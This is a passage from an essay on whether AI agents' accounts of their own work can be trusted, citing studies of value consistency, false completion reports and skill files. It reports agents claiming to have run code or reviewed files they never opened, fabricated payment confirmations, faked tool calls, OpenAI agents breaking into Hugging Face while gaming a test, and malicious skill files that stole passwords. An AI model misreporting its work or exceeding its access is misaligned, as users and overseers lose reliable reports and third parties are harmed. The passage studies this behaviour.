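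A model that gives truthfulness and privacy no fixed order doesn't contradict itself if it chooses truthfulness in one dilemma and privacy in another. Forcing it to rank them can create a gap between its stated ranking and its choices. But some inconsistency seems to be real. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This rarely brought its choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further away. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios, and found a gap even when the models reasoned explicitly about their values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue closed the gap more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

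### Reports of work that never happened

A software agent does the jobs of both the shopper and the detective in Anscombe's story. It acts through tool calls, then reports what it did in its final message. In April 2025, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it gave the user a number and wrote that it had tested the number with a Python program and found it to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake.

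More recent models do have such tools, and they still report work they haven't done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to say how they had gone about it. The tasks were feasible, and all the files fitted into each model's input. If even one line found only in a given file reached the agent, the researchers counted it as having opened that file. By this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). Another language model then judged what their reports implied about those files:

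| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All twelve | 774 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim about its coverage, but its silence was also misleading because the user had asked how it did the review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. The overall rates probably don't apply to agents' work in general, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be long and tedious after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

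Other studies have found similar reports in everyday tasks. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries while cleaning up a Gmail account, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a Spotify account but gave up on removing others. It marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions, so its sentences were true but would have misled a user. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 10.3% of the failures users reported involved an agent giving a false account of its own actions. Those reports can include only the failures that users noticed.

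A false report can also lead to further action. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a "Pay" button and reported a payment confirmation message that had not appeared. It then created real calendar events from booking details it had never seen.

Not all of these cases look like attempts to deceive. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the result said that the tool had failed. Agents that received a clear error message reported it honestly. *MCAIR* (2026) accordingly defines a false completion report without mentioning intent. A report is unfaithful if

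φ_report > φ_exec

where φ_report is 1 if the report claims that the agent completed the task and φ_exec is 1 if the record of its actions supports this, and each is otherwise 0.

Missing error messages can't explain the false claims in the file reviews, since an agent that never opens a file gets no misleading result from it. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of finished work. A grader who sees only the final message may prefer a confident claim to an honest admission. OpenAI has blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed full coverage in 48% of their incomplete reviews.

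### What a log can refute

Opening a file happens outside the network, and the harness can record it. If an agent writes that it read all forty files but the log shows that it received nothing from twelve of them, the claim is false. Checking this requires no knowledge of the network's computation. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) turns the same idea into a rule that a program can apply. An answer counts as fabricated if it reports a tool result but the log shows that no tool returned anything.

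Suppose a model writes that a doctor should tell a patient the truth "because trust is hard to rebuild". We can argue about whether trust is hard to rebuild, but that only tests whether the reason is a good one. We can't look up an event to find out whether that reason led the model to its opinion. Someone could save the network's activations, but no one can yet read the basis of an opinion from them as easily as a file name from a log. Experiments with planted hints or altered chains of thought give some evidence, but they usually show how a model tends to behave over many runs and can't settle a single case as directly as a log can.

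An agent also has less excuse for a false report about its tool calls than for a false account of its reasoning. Sarkar argued that a model has no access to what produced its answer, but the tool calls and their results are part of the text from which the agent writes its report. This changes when an agent delegates. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from the agents working under it without checking them. It is then relying on their word, as Bob relied on Alice's when he told Carol that it would rain.

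People can use an agent's log to refute its justifications as well as its reports. Suppose an agent writes, "The program is ready to release because I ran the tests and they all passed." Passing results would be a good reason to release the program. But if the log shows that the agent ran no tests, there are no results to support its claim, though the program may still be ready.

Even if the agent did run the tests, the log can't show that it recommended the release because of them, since it might have recommended the release anyway. The log also has to be one that the agent can't tamper with. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the incident showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

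### Skills in a text file

Developers increasingly give agents written skills, which are files that an agent reads when it needs them and then carries out. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a skill as

S = (C, π, T, R)

where C says when to use the skill, π what to do, T when to stop, and R what the skill is called and what information it needs and returns. A skill for refunds might apply when a customer returns an item. It would tell the agent to look up the order, check the date and send the payment, and to stop when the payment system confirms it. Such files can do harm as well. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A person could have read the same files without losing anything.

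Jiang and colleagues call skills the procedural memory of an agent and compare them to knowing how. If they are right, procedural knowledge can be text. They report that on a benchmark called SkillsBench, curated skills raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered the rates by 1.3 points, apparently because some were wrong or too specific. So even an agent that writes very well may be able to do a task without being able to write useful instructions for it.

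A skill file has no effect until an agent follows it, and the file doesn't contain the ability to follow it. The agent has to recognise that a customer's angry email is a request for a refund, and that the "date" in the file means the date of delivery. More instructions would need interpreting too, as in Ryle's regress, so the file works only because the model already has a good deal of competence that nobody wrote down.

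The tasks also suit written instructions unusually well. A guide to cycling leaves out how hard to turn the handlebar, exactly when to turn it, and how far the bicycle is leaning at that moment. A command to send a payment needs no particular force, its exact timing usually doesn't matter, and its result comes back as text. The step in the file may even be identical to the command, whereas an instruction to turn a handlebar is always distinct from the movement it describes.

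In *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) propose storing procedures as graphs of goals and what each goal requires, and they explicitly set aside motor skills. In the video game Minecraft, for example, a diamond axe requires diamonds, which require an iron pickaxe, which requires iron. Without such a graph, models sometimes try to smelt diamonds instead of mining the ore. The graph gives the model the right order of steps, and the game handles the physical details of mining. A robot following the same steps in a real mine would still have to handle those details itself, and they would be most of its work.

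Benchmarks used to show a gap between factual and procedural knowledge also mostly test writing rather than action. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divided 345 topics in computer security into factual, conceptual and procedural knowledge, and tested twelve models with 11,050 multiple-choice questions. It reported notable gaps in procedural knowledge, particularly of specialised tools and uncommon commands. But choosing the right command from a list requires only knowing a fact about a procedure. People also write less about uncommon commands, so the models may have lacked ordinary facts about them.

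*InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tested whether models could reconstruct the methods of famous investors. The first step in Warren Buffett's checklist, for instance, is to decide whether he understands the business. A model that applies the checklist to a drug company should stop there, because Buffett has said that he doesn't understand drug companies. In an early pilot, models scored 16 points lower on procedural questions than on factual ones. In the newer version, all four models scored slightly higher on procedural questions, and Chen and Qu now attribute the earlier drop to the pilot. They still find a weakness when they score each step of a method separately. On that measure, the best models got about 0.77 on reconstructing methods and about 0.6 on applying them to new cases, while Claude's overall score for reconstruction was 0.93. Chen and Qu describe these results as preliminary,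 partly because different judges scored different models.

Step-by-step scoring is an improvement because fluent prose can hide a missing step. But a model could write every step correctly and still buy the drug company's stock if given a trading account. To test this, researchers would have to ask it for the steps and then let it trade, much as Schmied and colleagues did with their buttons.
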